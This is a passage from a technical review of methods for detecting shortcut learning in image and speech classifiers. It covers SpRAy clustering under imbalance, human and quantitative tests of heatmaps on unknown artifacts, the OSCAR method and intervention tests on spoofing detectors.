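ECG readers have an advantage over people who audit photographs because cardiology has detailed rules about which wave in which lead indicates a disease. Wagner and colleagues turned some of these rules into concepts and confirmed with TCAV that their networks consistently used the Sokolow-Lyon index for LVH. An auditor who knows this rule has good reason to suspect a prototype for LVH that depends on the first second of lead II.

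## When almost every training image carries the artifact: clustering under strong imbalance

In the heart recordings, noise in half of a class was already too common for the affected recordings to stand apart. If nearly every image in a class carries the artifact, the unusual images are the few without it. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in this situation. Several methods for correcting a model require labels showing which training images contain the artifact. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy's clusters to supply those labels, which is harder than identifying a suspicious group.

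### Five datasets with very few exceptions

Each dataset has two classes and one irrelevant cue with two values, such as a dark or a bright background. Each combination of class and cue value is a group, giving four groups. The last two columns give the uncorrected model's test accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Dataset | Task | Irrelevant cue | Worst group, symmetric version | Worst group, asymmetric version |
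|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 1.8% | 12.0% |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender | 38.2% | 40.6% |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue with or without breast cancer metastases | Colour cast from one of two hospitals | 9.2% | 42.1% |
| Follicles | Primordial or growing ovarian follicle | Follicle size | 48.1% (one version only) | |

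In the symmetric versions, 98% of the images in each class have the cue value that goes with the class, and the remaining 2%, the exceptions, have the other value. In the asymmetric versions, one class is split evenly and the other is split 98% to 2%. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, so a class with exceptions has eight of them for training and two for validation. Follicles is a real medical dataset of 1,507 images with a natural, weaker correlation, and its smallest group has 117 images.

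Delzer and Bender trained a randomly initialized ResNet-18 on each version. The model trained on symmetric Squares classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, but only 51.1% of a test set in which all four groups were the same size, because it had learned to rely almost entirely on the background.

### From clusters to labels

They ran SpRAy on one class at a time, using the training and validation images together. They computed latent relevances with a variant of LRP, calculated the spectral embedding, and tried four automatic clustering algorithms on the embedded images. These almost never produced usable labels, though DBSCAN occasionally did.

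They therefore drew the clusters by hand. They made t-SNE and UMAP maps of the embedding, opened them in ViRelAy (a program for exploring such maps), outlined the groups they saw, and gave every image in a group the same label. The choice of layer affected the labels most. For Squares, a middle layer separated bright from dark backgrounds better than a layer near the output. For the other datasets, late layers usually worked best. Clear heatmaps did not reliably lead to good clusters, and some of the most readable ones, for the CelebA faces, led to poor clusters.

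The resulting labels are a best case, because the researchers knew which cue to look for and could keep changing the settings until the map showed it. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their results.

### How many exceptions SpRAy found

Delzer and Bender report what share of each group found with SpRAy had the correct label. These percentages and the group sizes give the following counts:

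| Dataset and class | True exceptions | Images labelled as exceptions | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, metastases | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, metastases | 10 | 11 | 9 |
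| Follicles, primordial | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| Follicles, growing | 114 | 145 | 92 |

They obtained no usable labels for the healthy tissue in symmetric Camelyon17, for asymmetric Smiling, or for either version of Blond. (One sentence in the paper says they dropped symmetric Smiling, but the results tables show they dropped the asymmetric version.) The Follicles counts are doubtful because they imply 660 large growing follicles, while the dataset description mentions only 459.

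Overall accuracy is misleading here. For the faces that are not smiling, 94% of the labels are correct, but labelling every image as ordinary would have been correct for 98%. The labels are still more useful than a uniform label, because the 30 images labelled as exceptions include six of the ten true exceptions.

Imbalance can't be the only reason for poor labels. In asymmetric Camelyon17, each hospital supplied half of the healthy tissue images, yet only 67% of the labels for these images were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. In the imbalanced class of the same dataset, SpRAy found nine of the ten exceptions.

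### Why very small groups get lost

SpRAy commonly links each image to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones. If that number is 20 and a class has ten exceptions, each exception can link to at most nine others like it, so at least 11 of its links must go to ordinary images. These links are weak if the exceptions are very different from the ordinary images, which probably explains the success on Squares. If the difference is moderate, the links connect the exceptions strongly to the rest of the class.

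The eigenvectors favour divisions of the class that cut few strong links. Approximately, they minimise this cost:

cost = (link strength cut ÷ total link strength of part 1) + (link strength cut ÷ total link strength of part 2)

A small part has little total link strength, so even a few links to the other images make it expensive to separate. In an invented class of 500 images, all with the same total link strength, three possible divisions might compare as follows:

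| Division | Share of link strength cut, smaller part | Share cut, other part | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 exceptions and the rest | 50% | 1% | 0.51 |
| Two halves with different backgrounds | 10% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 30 images with a black bar and the rest | 5% | 0.3% | 0.05 |

The black bar and the backgrounds would dominate the leading eigenvectors, and the exceptions might appear only in later ones that the auditor leaves out.

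Delzer and Bender saw both of these patterns. In symmetric Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital had a black bar, and SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the colour cast. In Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. With so few images, such features can correlate with a class by chance. These groups count as failures because they don't match the intended labels, but an auditor looking for unknown shortcuts might have wanted to see them. Nobody tested whether the models relied on the bar or the backgrounds.

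Imbalance also causes problems when the embedded images are clustered. The k-means algorithm chooses clusters to minimise the total squared distance between images and the centre of their cluster. Suppose 490 ordinary images vary along one line with a standard deviation of 1, and ten identical exceptions lie 5 standard deviations from their average. Separating the exceptions leaves a total squared distance of about 490. Splitting the ordinary images at their average and grouping the exceptions with the nearer half leaves only about 350. The algorithm would therefore split the majority even though the exceptions are far away. With 250 images of each kind and the same distance between their averages, it would separate the two kinds correctly.

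A person looking at the map can ignore such a split, which helps explain why drawing clusters by hand worked better. But UMAP also tended to break the majority into several pieces, and an auditor who doesn't know how many strategies to expect could mistake any piece for a separate strategy.

### Why complex cues are hard to cluster

A complex cue makes the effect of small groups worse. Background brightness is a single property, but a model may infer gender from a beard, make-up, a hairstyle or the shape of a chin. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different one of these features, and three images of men have relevances of (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5). All three predictions depend on gender, but the cosine similarity between any two of these relevance vectors is zero. The images with beards might form their own cluster if there are hundreds of exceptions, but ten exceptions may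 include only two or three images of each kind.

Some cues also lack a natural boundary. Every image in Smiling has a watermark whose opacity can take any value from 0 to 1. The researchers labelled it transparent below 0.5 and opaque above. A watermark at 0.49 and one at 0.51 get different labels, although the model treats them almost identically, so no clustering of relevances could reliably tell them apart. Follicle size has the same problem. On the t-SNE maps, images often formed a continuous band ordered by the value of the cue, without a gap.

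A third possible reason is that the model relied on the cue less. SpRAy clusters images by what the model uses, and the Blond models classified about 40% of their worst group correctly, compared with 2% for symmetric Squares. The model for asymmetric Camelyon17 also relied on its cue less than the symmetric one, which could explain the poor labels for its evenly split class. But weak reliance can't explain asymmetric Smiling, where the model classified only 1% of its worst group correctly and SpRAy produced no usable labels.

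### What the wrong labels cost

Delzer and Bender corrected the same models twice, first with the true labels and then with SpRAy's. They used four methods that need labels:

- Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) retrains the model with more weight on the groups where its errors are largest.
- DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.
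- P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation) uses a CAV for the cue to remove that direction from the activations.
- RR-ClArC (right reason class artifact compensation) retrains the model with a penalty for being sensitive to that direction.

The table gives the average of the accuracies in the four groups, with true labels before the slash and SpRAy labels after it.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
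|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1 / 52.1% | 61.3 / 64.2% | 78.6 / 76.1% | 79.6 / 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9 / 68.8% | 77.1 / 76.8% | 85.2 / 76.2% | 92.4 / 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5 / 54.0% | 56.3 / 59.6% | 65.9 / 64.6% | 68.7 / 57.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8 / 77.5% | 81.0 / 77.0% | 81.5 / 76.5% | 75.1 / 75.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7 / 76.1% | 79.2 / 73.5% | 76.6 / 78.3% | 79.8 / 68.8% |

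On average, correction raised accuracy by 10.6 points with true labels and 7.8 points with SpRAy labels, so errors in the SpRAy labels removed about a quarter of the gain. DFR's gain shrank the most, by 3.9 points on average, followed by RR-ClArC's with 3.4, P-ClArC's with 3.2 and Group DRO's with 0.8.

These averages are rough. The labels for Squares were almost perfect, yet switching to them changed the results by between −9.0 and +7.2 points. Most of that variation must be chance. The researchers chose each method's final model by its average group accuracy on the validation data, where a group of exceptions has only two images, so a single image can change that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5.

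Wrong labels cause some of their harm when they are used to select a model. For Smiling, RR-ClArC scored 11.7 points lower with SpRAy labels than with true labels. But one of the 20 candidates with the best validation scores would have done about as well as the model chosen with true labels. The noisy labels were good enough to train a corrected model, but the mislabelled validation images led the researchers to choose a worse one. An auditor who can check only a few labels by hand should probably start with the validation set.

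The table also leaves out the worst cases, in which there were no SpRAy labels to use. With true labels, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy by 26 points on symmetric Camelyon17 and by 21 on asymmetric Smiling. An auditor who depended on SpRAy would have missed both gains. For Blond, the missing labels mattered little, because none of the four methods gained more than 2.4 points even with true labels.

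A fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), avoids group labels. It edits images until the model's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the class has really changed, and CFKD adds the images whose class has stayed the same to the training data. It beat all four methods with SpRAy labels on every dataset in the table except Camelyon17. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the researchers replaced the expert with a model trained on balanced data, an advantage none of the other methods had. Bender also led the development of CFKD.

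### Are there alternatives to SpRAy?

Delzer and Bender say they know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy for this labelling, apart from doing it by hand. They work at TU Berlin, as do some of SpRAy's originators, so they may know SpRAy better than they know competing methods, although their results for it are not favourable.

Other methods can also find such groups without group labels. *ExMap* (2024) also clusters heatmaps and uses the clusters as labels for correction. It closely resembles SpRAy and may have the same weaknesses. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty to identify where the model relies too heavily on irrelevant features.

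Prediction errors offer a more different approach. A model that follows a shortcut gets the exceptions wrong, so its mistakes should contain many of them. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, send the images a network classifies correctly to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" branch, then train a separate output for each. They calculate the share of exceptions among the errors as

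share = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) ÷ (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of images in which the cue matches the class, and ε is the share of predictions that don't follow the cue. With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, exceptions make up 72% of the errors. At the 98% correlation in the symmetric datasets, the same ε gives 50%.

In one test by Garg and colleagues, colour matched the class in 99.5% of handwritten digits, so each class had roughly 50 exceptions among more than 10,000 images. The hard branches captured 84% of the exceptions. The easy branches kept 98.7% of the ordinary images, but the remaining 1.3% would be about 140 images per class, so a hard branch could still contain more ordinary images than exceptions. On skin images with coloured patches as the cue, the hard branch captured only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch. Garg and colleagues also warn that severe class imbalance could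 make the method less reliable.

Using errors to find exceptions requires a model that still makes errors. Delzer and Bender trained nine models, and seven of them classified every training image correctly because they had memorised the exceptions. An auditor would have to stop training early or use predictions on images held out of training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) instead proposes a test for fully trained models. The test blurs each training image and checks whether the prediction changes, on the theory that memorised answers are more fragile than answers based on a shared rule.

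Kumar tried this test on Waterbirds, where 95% of water birds appear on water and 95% of land birds on land. It flagged 462 of 4,795 images, including 169 of the 240 images that break this pattern. In the smallest group, water birds on land, it found 39 of 56. Retraining with these labels raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while retraining with the true labels gave 85.8%. The evidence is limited to one dataset and one training run. Blurring also preserves a background of water or forest but could erase a small watermark, and the predictions that change might then be the ones that depend on the shortcut.

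The claim that SpRAy has no alternative is therefore too strong, although none of these tests used groups as small as eight training images in a dataset of 800. Errors and blurring also only pick out images, so somebody still has to work out what those images have in common. Garg and colleagues did this by computing heatmaps for each branch. For benign skin lesions, the heatmaps highlighted a coloured ring around the lesion for the easy branch and the lesion itself for the hard branch.

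## Heatmaps tested on shortcuts the viewer does not know about

In the audits of medical datasets described so far, the people reading the results knew which artifact to look for. But in the most common check, a developer just opens heatmaps one at a time and judges whether the highlighted regions make sense. A heatmap may leave out an artifact the model uses, or highlight one the model ignores. Even an accurate heatmap doesn't help if the viewer doesn't recognise the artifact as a problem.

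*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested all of this, including whether people notice a shortcut they haven't been told about. A "post hoc" explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model.

### Known and unknown artifacts

The researchers tested networks that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. They added one of three artifacts to images in a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

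To check whether a model relied on an artifact, they added the artifact to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the artifact. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every artifact and class. The normal models are an important control, because a highlighted artifact is evidence of a shortcut only if the heatmaps of normal models don't highlight it too.

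They compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table gives the range across four gradient-based heatmap methods and the three tasks.

| Heatmaps compared | Better if | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on an image with the artifact; ideal heatmap marking only the artifact | High | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
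| Shortcut model and clean model, both on an image without the artifact | Low | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| Shortcut model and clean model, both on an image with the artifact | Low | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |
| Clean model on an image with the artifact; ideal heatmap marking only the artifact | Low | 0.41–0.81 | Not reported |

In the first row, which covers known artifacts, the heatmaps marked the tag fairly well and the stripes about as well, but largely missed the blur. A second table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for blur in the hand X-rays under a different label, which contradicts the first table if both measure the same thing. Blur is also harder to recognise than a tag. A heatmap that highlights the background of a dog photograph shows where the evidence is, but the cue could be grass, colour or sharpness. Brightness in the chest X-rays caused the same difficulty.

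The second row represents an auditor who opens only images without the artifact. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the auditor could not detect the shortcut from these heatmaps, because they look too much like a clean model's. Their results support this only for guided backpropagation, which scored 0.64 to 0.75 with the tag. The other three methods scored 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. But the shortcut may not be the cause of the difference, since separately trained networks often produce different heatmaps, as the heart-recording models did. The score therefore needs a baseline from pairs of clean models. A real auditor also has no clean model to compare with.

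Heatmaps of images without the artifact can sometimes reveal a shortcut. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained on photographs in which every car, but no cat, had a small white square in the top-left corner. On images without the square, the highest point of the heatmap still fell in that corner 92% of the time with Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, and 56% of the time with a simple gradient heatmap. An empty corner meant "cat" in the training data, so the corner was informative with or without the square. A viewer who saw heatmap after heatmap highlight an empty corner would have good reason to investigate. This clue is available only when the artifact has a fixed position and appears in nearly all of one class.

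### False alarms

The fourth row of the table is the strongest evidence against heatmaps. When Adebayo and colleagues added a tag to an image and gave it to a clean model, the heatmap often marked the tag. For dog breeds, the clean model's plain gradient heatmap matched the ideal tag heatmap slightly better (0.76) than the shortcut model's did (0.71). A viewer who knew about the tag and saw it highlighted could therefore have rejected the clean model as well as the shortcut model.

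They also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV, the concept test that Pahde and colleagues also used on the heart recordings, detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it produced fewer false alarms. It was less reliable at detecting blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results did not differ significantly between shortcut and clean models, so an auditor who didn't think to test for a hospital tag would not discover that a model relied on it.

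The third kind, influence functions, ranks training images by how much they affect the model's error on a test image. If the test image had a tag, the top-ranked training images tended to have one too. But the auditor has to choose a tagged test image and notice the tag. The ranking could even be reassuring, because a larger share of the top-ranked images came from the correct class when the model used a shortcut, and people may take that as a sign of a good model.

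Automatic concept discovery can miss a shortcut that the viewer has not guessed. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses them as concepts. In a check by Adebayo and colleagues, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### What people did with the explanations

In the human study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows median ratings.

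| Participants saw | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warned | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the unwarned groups clearly rejected the shortcut model. Among the warned groups, only the one with TCAV scores did.

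The explanations did have some effect. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only predictions, and Adebayo and colleagues mark this result as statistically significant. The clean model's median stayed at 4, so heatmaps made unwarned viewers somewhat less confident in the shortcut model alone, though a neutral rating would be unlikely to stop anyone from using it. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both models to 3, so they created general doubt without helping people tell the models apart.

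The result with heatmaps stayed at 3 even with a warning. This seems to conflict with the paper's main conclusion, that explanations can identify a visible shortcut if the practitioner knows about it beforehand. Knowing about the artifact may be necessary, but in this study it was not enough for people using heatmaps.

Only 51 of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Judging dog breeds also requires no medical knowledge. A radiologist might spot an irrelevant highlighted region in an X-ray much faster, or be more inclined to find a medical reason for it.

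### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), arguing that the SSIM-based measures are hard to interpret because nobody knows what score a useless explanation would get. When they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise in a test with simple shapes, the noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known artifacts, compared with 1.000 for a perfect heatmap. The problem may be smaller for X-rays, since Adebayo and colleagues found that two unrelated natural images score close to zero. Still, the ranges in the table above are safer for comparing heatmaps with each other than for judging whether any of them is good.

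Cardozo and colleagues propose a different test, in which a second network classifies a single explanation as coming from a shortcut model or a clean one. For each artifact, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones. They trained the second network on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The artifacts were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. With integrated gradients heatmaps, the second network was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and 99% to 100% of the time on rendered three-dimensional ones. For the three-dimensional shapes, the network was at least 98% accurate even with heatmaps of images that had no artifact and came from classes unrelated to the artifact, although people can see nothing suspicious in these heatmaps.

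Heatmaps can therefore contain much more evidence of a shortcut than viewers notice. But this does not give an auditor a way to find unknown shortcuts. The second network learned from 140 labelled models, half of them trained with the artifact, while an auditor normally has one model and no examples of its shortcut. The experiment supports the title's claim that explanations may be effective for unknown correlations only in the sense that the heatmaps contain the relevant information, since the second network needed labelled examples to detect it.

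### A more favourable test on chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more positive conclusion about some methods. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images after adding an artifact to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images with the disease. The artifact was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area covering part of the bottom of the image. The test images had the artifact in the same proportion, so the test scores improved as the shortcut became more useful.

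The study compared six methods, five of them post-hoc methods applied to a ResNet50. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM use gradients. LIME and SHAP change or hide regions of the image to estimate how much each contributes to the output. Gifsplanation generates altered versions of the X-ray that change the prediction. The sixth, Attri-Net, is a classifier designed to be interpretable, so it replaces the ResNet50 instead of explaining it.

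Their first score, confounder sensitivity, uses the 10% of pixels with the highest values in the heatmap:

sensitivity = artifact pixels among the top 10% ÷ all artifact pixels

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and a tag covers 200 of them. If 150 of those are among the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels, the sensitivity is 0.75. A random heatmap would score about 0.10. The maximum score is lower for artifacts larger than 1,000 pixels, and is 0.50 for one that covers 2,000. The second score is the correlation between the heatmaps of the same image with and without the artifact. It should be low if the model relies on the artifact, because the explanation should change when the prediction does.

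SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on both scores. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute its success to the tag's small size, which lets one of SHAP's regions cover it completely. A long, thin line probably crosses many regions and fills little of each, so no region stands out.

Attri-Net gave the most balanced results and was the only method to show the bright lines in a form that people could easily interpret. For each disease, it first generates a map of the relevant features, and a simple logistic regression then makes the prediction from that map. An artifact can therefore affect the prediction only through the map. This design also means that Attri-Net can't audit a model that a hospital already uses.

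Guided backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the artifact. This is weaker evidence of another false alarm than it seems, because Sun and colleagues scored only images whose prediction changed when they added the artifact, even for models trained without it. The artifact did affect the prediction in those images, perhaps because it was unfamiliar, so a heatmap that marked it was not necessarily wrong.

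The scoring also assumes that the viewer knows where the artifact is. A sensitivity of 0.9 shows that the heatmap marks the tag, but not whether an uninformed person would notice the tag among the other highlighted pixels. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking existing models and leave tests with people to future work.

### False alarms revisited in 2026

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) provide a stricter test of false alarms. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 images of each, under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it helped with the task. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it appeared on none.

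The first group of networks used the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.92 on test images with the same watermark pattern as their training images, but 0.79 when cats and dogs had watermarks equally often. Networks trained on images where cats and dogs had watermarks equally often scored 0.89 on both test sets.

The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. For five heatmap methods, Clark and colleagues divided the average relevance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Even networks trained on images without watermarks produced heatmaps that highlighted the watermark. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, gave similar pictures.

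Two of the five methods were versions of LRP, with the settings that researchers had used in 2019 to argue that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark on the pictures. That classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but a heatmap highlighting it could not prove that alone. The shares of relevance that Pahde and colleagues measured on their planted artifacts, such as 55% on the microscope rim, do not prove reliance either, because a conspicuous black circle might attract relevance in a clean model too. The attacked test sets are much better evidence that a model relies on an artifact.

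Clark and colleagues used the absolute value of each pixel's relevance, which discards whether the pixel counted for or against a class. This may make the heatmaps look worse than they are, because an auditor who kept the signs might be able to separate the networks that used the watermark from those that only responded to its edges.

### Replacing the viewer with a correlation

Some researchers have tried to audit models without judging heatmaps by eye. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations), which compares the heatmaps of three models. The first is the model under audit. The second predicts an attribute suspected of being a shortcut, such as the patient's sex. The third is a baseline trained for the same task as the audited model, but on data in which the attribute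 is roughly balanced across the classes.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every test image with each model, and divide it into regions.
2. Average the values in each region and rank the regions from most to least important.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all test images, which gives one list of ranks per model.
4. Measure how well the audited model's list agrees with the attribute model's list after removing what the baseline can explain.

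The last step uses a partial correlation. If T is the audited model, A the attribute model, B the baseline, and r the ordinary correlation between two lists, it equals

(r(T,A) − r(T,B) × r(A,B)) ÷ √((1 − r(T,B)²) × (1 − r(A,B)²))

In an invented example, T has a correlation of 0.8 with A and 0.5 with B, and A and B have a correlation of 0.4. The partial correlation is 0.6 ÷ 0.79 = 0.76, which suggests a shortcut. If T instead had a correlation of 0.4 with A and 0.95 with B, the partial correlation would be only 0.07, because the baseline would share almost everything that the audited model and the attribute model have in common.

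Achara and colleagues paired labels with attributes: hair colour with gender in CelebA, fluid around the lungs with sex in CheXpert, and Alzheimer's disease with sex in brain scans. For CelebA and CheXpert, only 50 of the 10,000 training images broke the link between label and attribute. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for the faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for the chest X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans.

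When they raised the share of exceptions in the training data to 40%, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. They suggest that gender cues in a face are in specific places, which a better-trained model can avoid, whereas sex affects much of a chest X-ray. This is plausible, but they acknowledge they can't be certain the X-ray cues are spread out.

OSCAR also distinguishes using an attribute from encoding it. A simple classifier predicted gender from the internal features of both the biased face model and the balanced baseline, with scores of 0.98 and 0.97. Yet the baseline was substantially more accurate on its worst group, so it evidently relied less on gender.

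The best evidence that OSCAR's regions matter comes from an intervention on a ResNet50 trained on faces. The researchers reweighted the network's last feature maps to weaken the shortcut regions and strengthen the task regions. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75%. When they moved the same weights to random places, it stayed at 21% on average. For the chest X-rays, it changed little, rising from 26% to 30% in one network and falling from 35% to 33% in another.

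The method's statistical tests deserve less weight. Achara and colleagues judge significance by shuffling the regions, which treats each one as an independent observation. Their default heatmaps for the ResNet50 come from a coarse 7 × 7 grid stretched over the image. Neighbouring regions therefore have similar values almost automatically, which probably makes the p-values too small.

An auditor can use OSCAR without knowing what a cue looks like or where it is, which helps with signs of sex in an X-ray that even doctors can't point to. But somebody must first suspect the attribute, label it in the data, and find enough exceptions to train a balanced baseline. If nobody has thought of the hospital tag, there is no tag model to compare with, so the auditor needs another method to find attributes to test. The images also have to line up, so that a region shows the same part of the body or face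 each time.

### Does clustering ask less of the viewer?

Defenders of explanation-based audits can reasonably reply to the human study that they don't ask anyone to judge a model from single heatmaps. Methods such as SpRAy sort many explanations into groups first, so the viewer only has to say what the images in a group have in common. Achara and colleagues want a more quantitative method, but they still credit clustering with exposing shortcuts without prior knowledge of the cue.

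Clustering can make a shortcut easier to notice than opening heatmaps at random. If 1% of a class has a hospital tag, an auditor who opens 20 random heatmaps has an 18% chance of seeing a tag. At 10%, the chance is 88%, but the auditor will typically see only two tags and may not recognize them as a shortcut. If clustering groups the tagged images together, all 20 images from that group may show a tag. Clustering latent relevances can also isolate cues that have no specific location in the image, as it did with brightness.

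Adebayo and colleagues did not test clustering, so their results do not refute this reply, but they do raise a problem for it, because sorting explanations can't remove an error that all of them share. Clark and colleagues pooled the heatmaps of all watermarked test images and extracted the pattern that accounted for most of the variation. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern, even for networks trained without watermarks. They did not run SpRAy, but the watermark's relative importance differed so much between images with and without it that clustering the heatmaps would probably separate them. An auditor could then find a distinct cluster of watermarked images even though the model ignores watermarks.

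Latent relevances may have less of this problem, because the group of band-aid images in the skin audit disappeared after retraining reduced the model's reliance on band-aids. But this evidence covers only one artifact in one network, and Clark and colleagues examined only input heatmaps, so the false-alarm rate of latent clustering is still unknown.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of OSCAR that combines correlation with clustering. The method calculates the agreement between the three models separately for each image, then groups images with similar patterns. Across five datasets, including ISIC2019 and CheXpert, the groups had different error rates, so an auditor can start with the images most likely to be misclassified. The maps need careful reading because a region can score highly when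 both models give it less importance than expected. Like the original, the method requires a known attribute, so it can't show whether clustering helps a viewer who doesn't already suspect a shortcut.

The missing experiment is a version of the 2022 human study that uses clusters. Researchers would show uninformed participants maps from both shortcut and clean models, then count how often participants named the planted artifact and how often they wrongly reported a shortcut in a clean model.

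## Recording faults found by changing the input

Heatmaps and clusters can suggest that a model uses a cue, but a heatmap can also highlight a watermark that doesn't affect the model's output. An *intervention* tests directly whether the model uses the cue. The auditor adds, removes or alters the cue, keeps everything else the same, and measures how the output changes. If a network diagnoses a heart attack from a recording with electrical hum, but not after the auditor filters out the hum, the hum influenced the diagnosis. The attacked test sets and the edited pacemakers in earlier sections were interventions.

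The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works even when the model's internals are secret. Its main limit, which TCAV and OSCAR share, is that somebody must first think of the cue.

### Telling a shortcut from damage

A model may do worse on altered inputs only because the alteration hid legitimate evidence, as a pasted band-aid can hide a lesion. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for anti-spoofing, the task of distinguishing real speech from fake. It separates the traces left by speech synthesis from by-products of making the dataset, such as unusually short pauses. Editing a finished recording can hide the traces of synthesis but can't rewrite them, so if an edit changes only a by-product and leaves the traces audible, a drop in performance points to a shortcut.

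Pauses suit this test because they contain few traces of synthesis. Removing a frequency band gives a more ambiguous result, since the band may contain traces that the detector should use.

Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence or noise to the beginning or end of recordings. Doing this to the fake recordings raised one network's detection cost, a weighted sum of its two kinds of error, by 44 to 66 times its original value. Adding noise over the whole recording raised it by at most 5 times, and cutting out a frequency band raised it by at most 14 times. They conclude that pauses are a dominant shortcut.

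These ratios look large partly because the network's original cost was only 0.004. Another network started at 0.109, and its cost rose by at most 1.4 times that value, yet both networks ended at about 0.26 with one kind of padding. The test also depends on the speech staying in the input. The networks take about four seconds of audio, so if the padding is added before the software trims the recording, four seconds of silence at the start would push out nearly all the speech.

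### Altering one class at a time

In *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) used a design that separates the two explanations more clearly. They altered recordings from ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of real and fake speech, in five ways: MP3 compression, white noise, loudness normalization, blanking the pauses, and μ-law encoding (a form of compression used in telephony). For each alteration, they chose which of four subsets to change: real or fake speech, in the training or the test data. They then retrained two detectors, an older statistical one (a Gaussian mixture model, or GMM) and a neural network called AASIST.

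Their measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector accepts equals the share of real recordings it rejects. A perfect detector scores 0%, guessing gives 50%, and a detector that swaps the classes scores close to 100%. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for altering real speech in training and the second is for altering fake speech.

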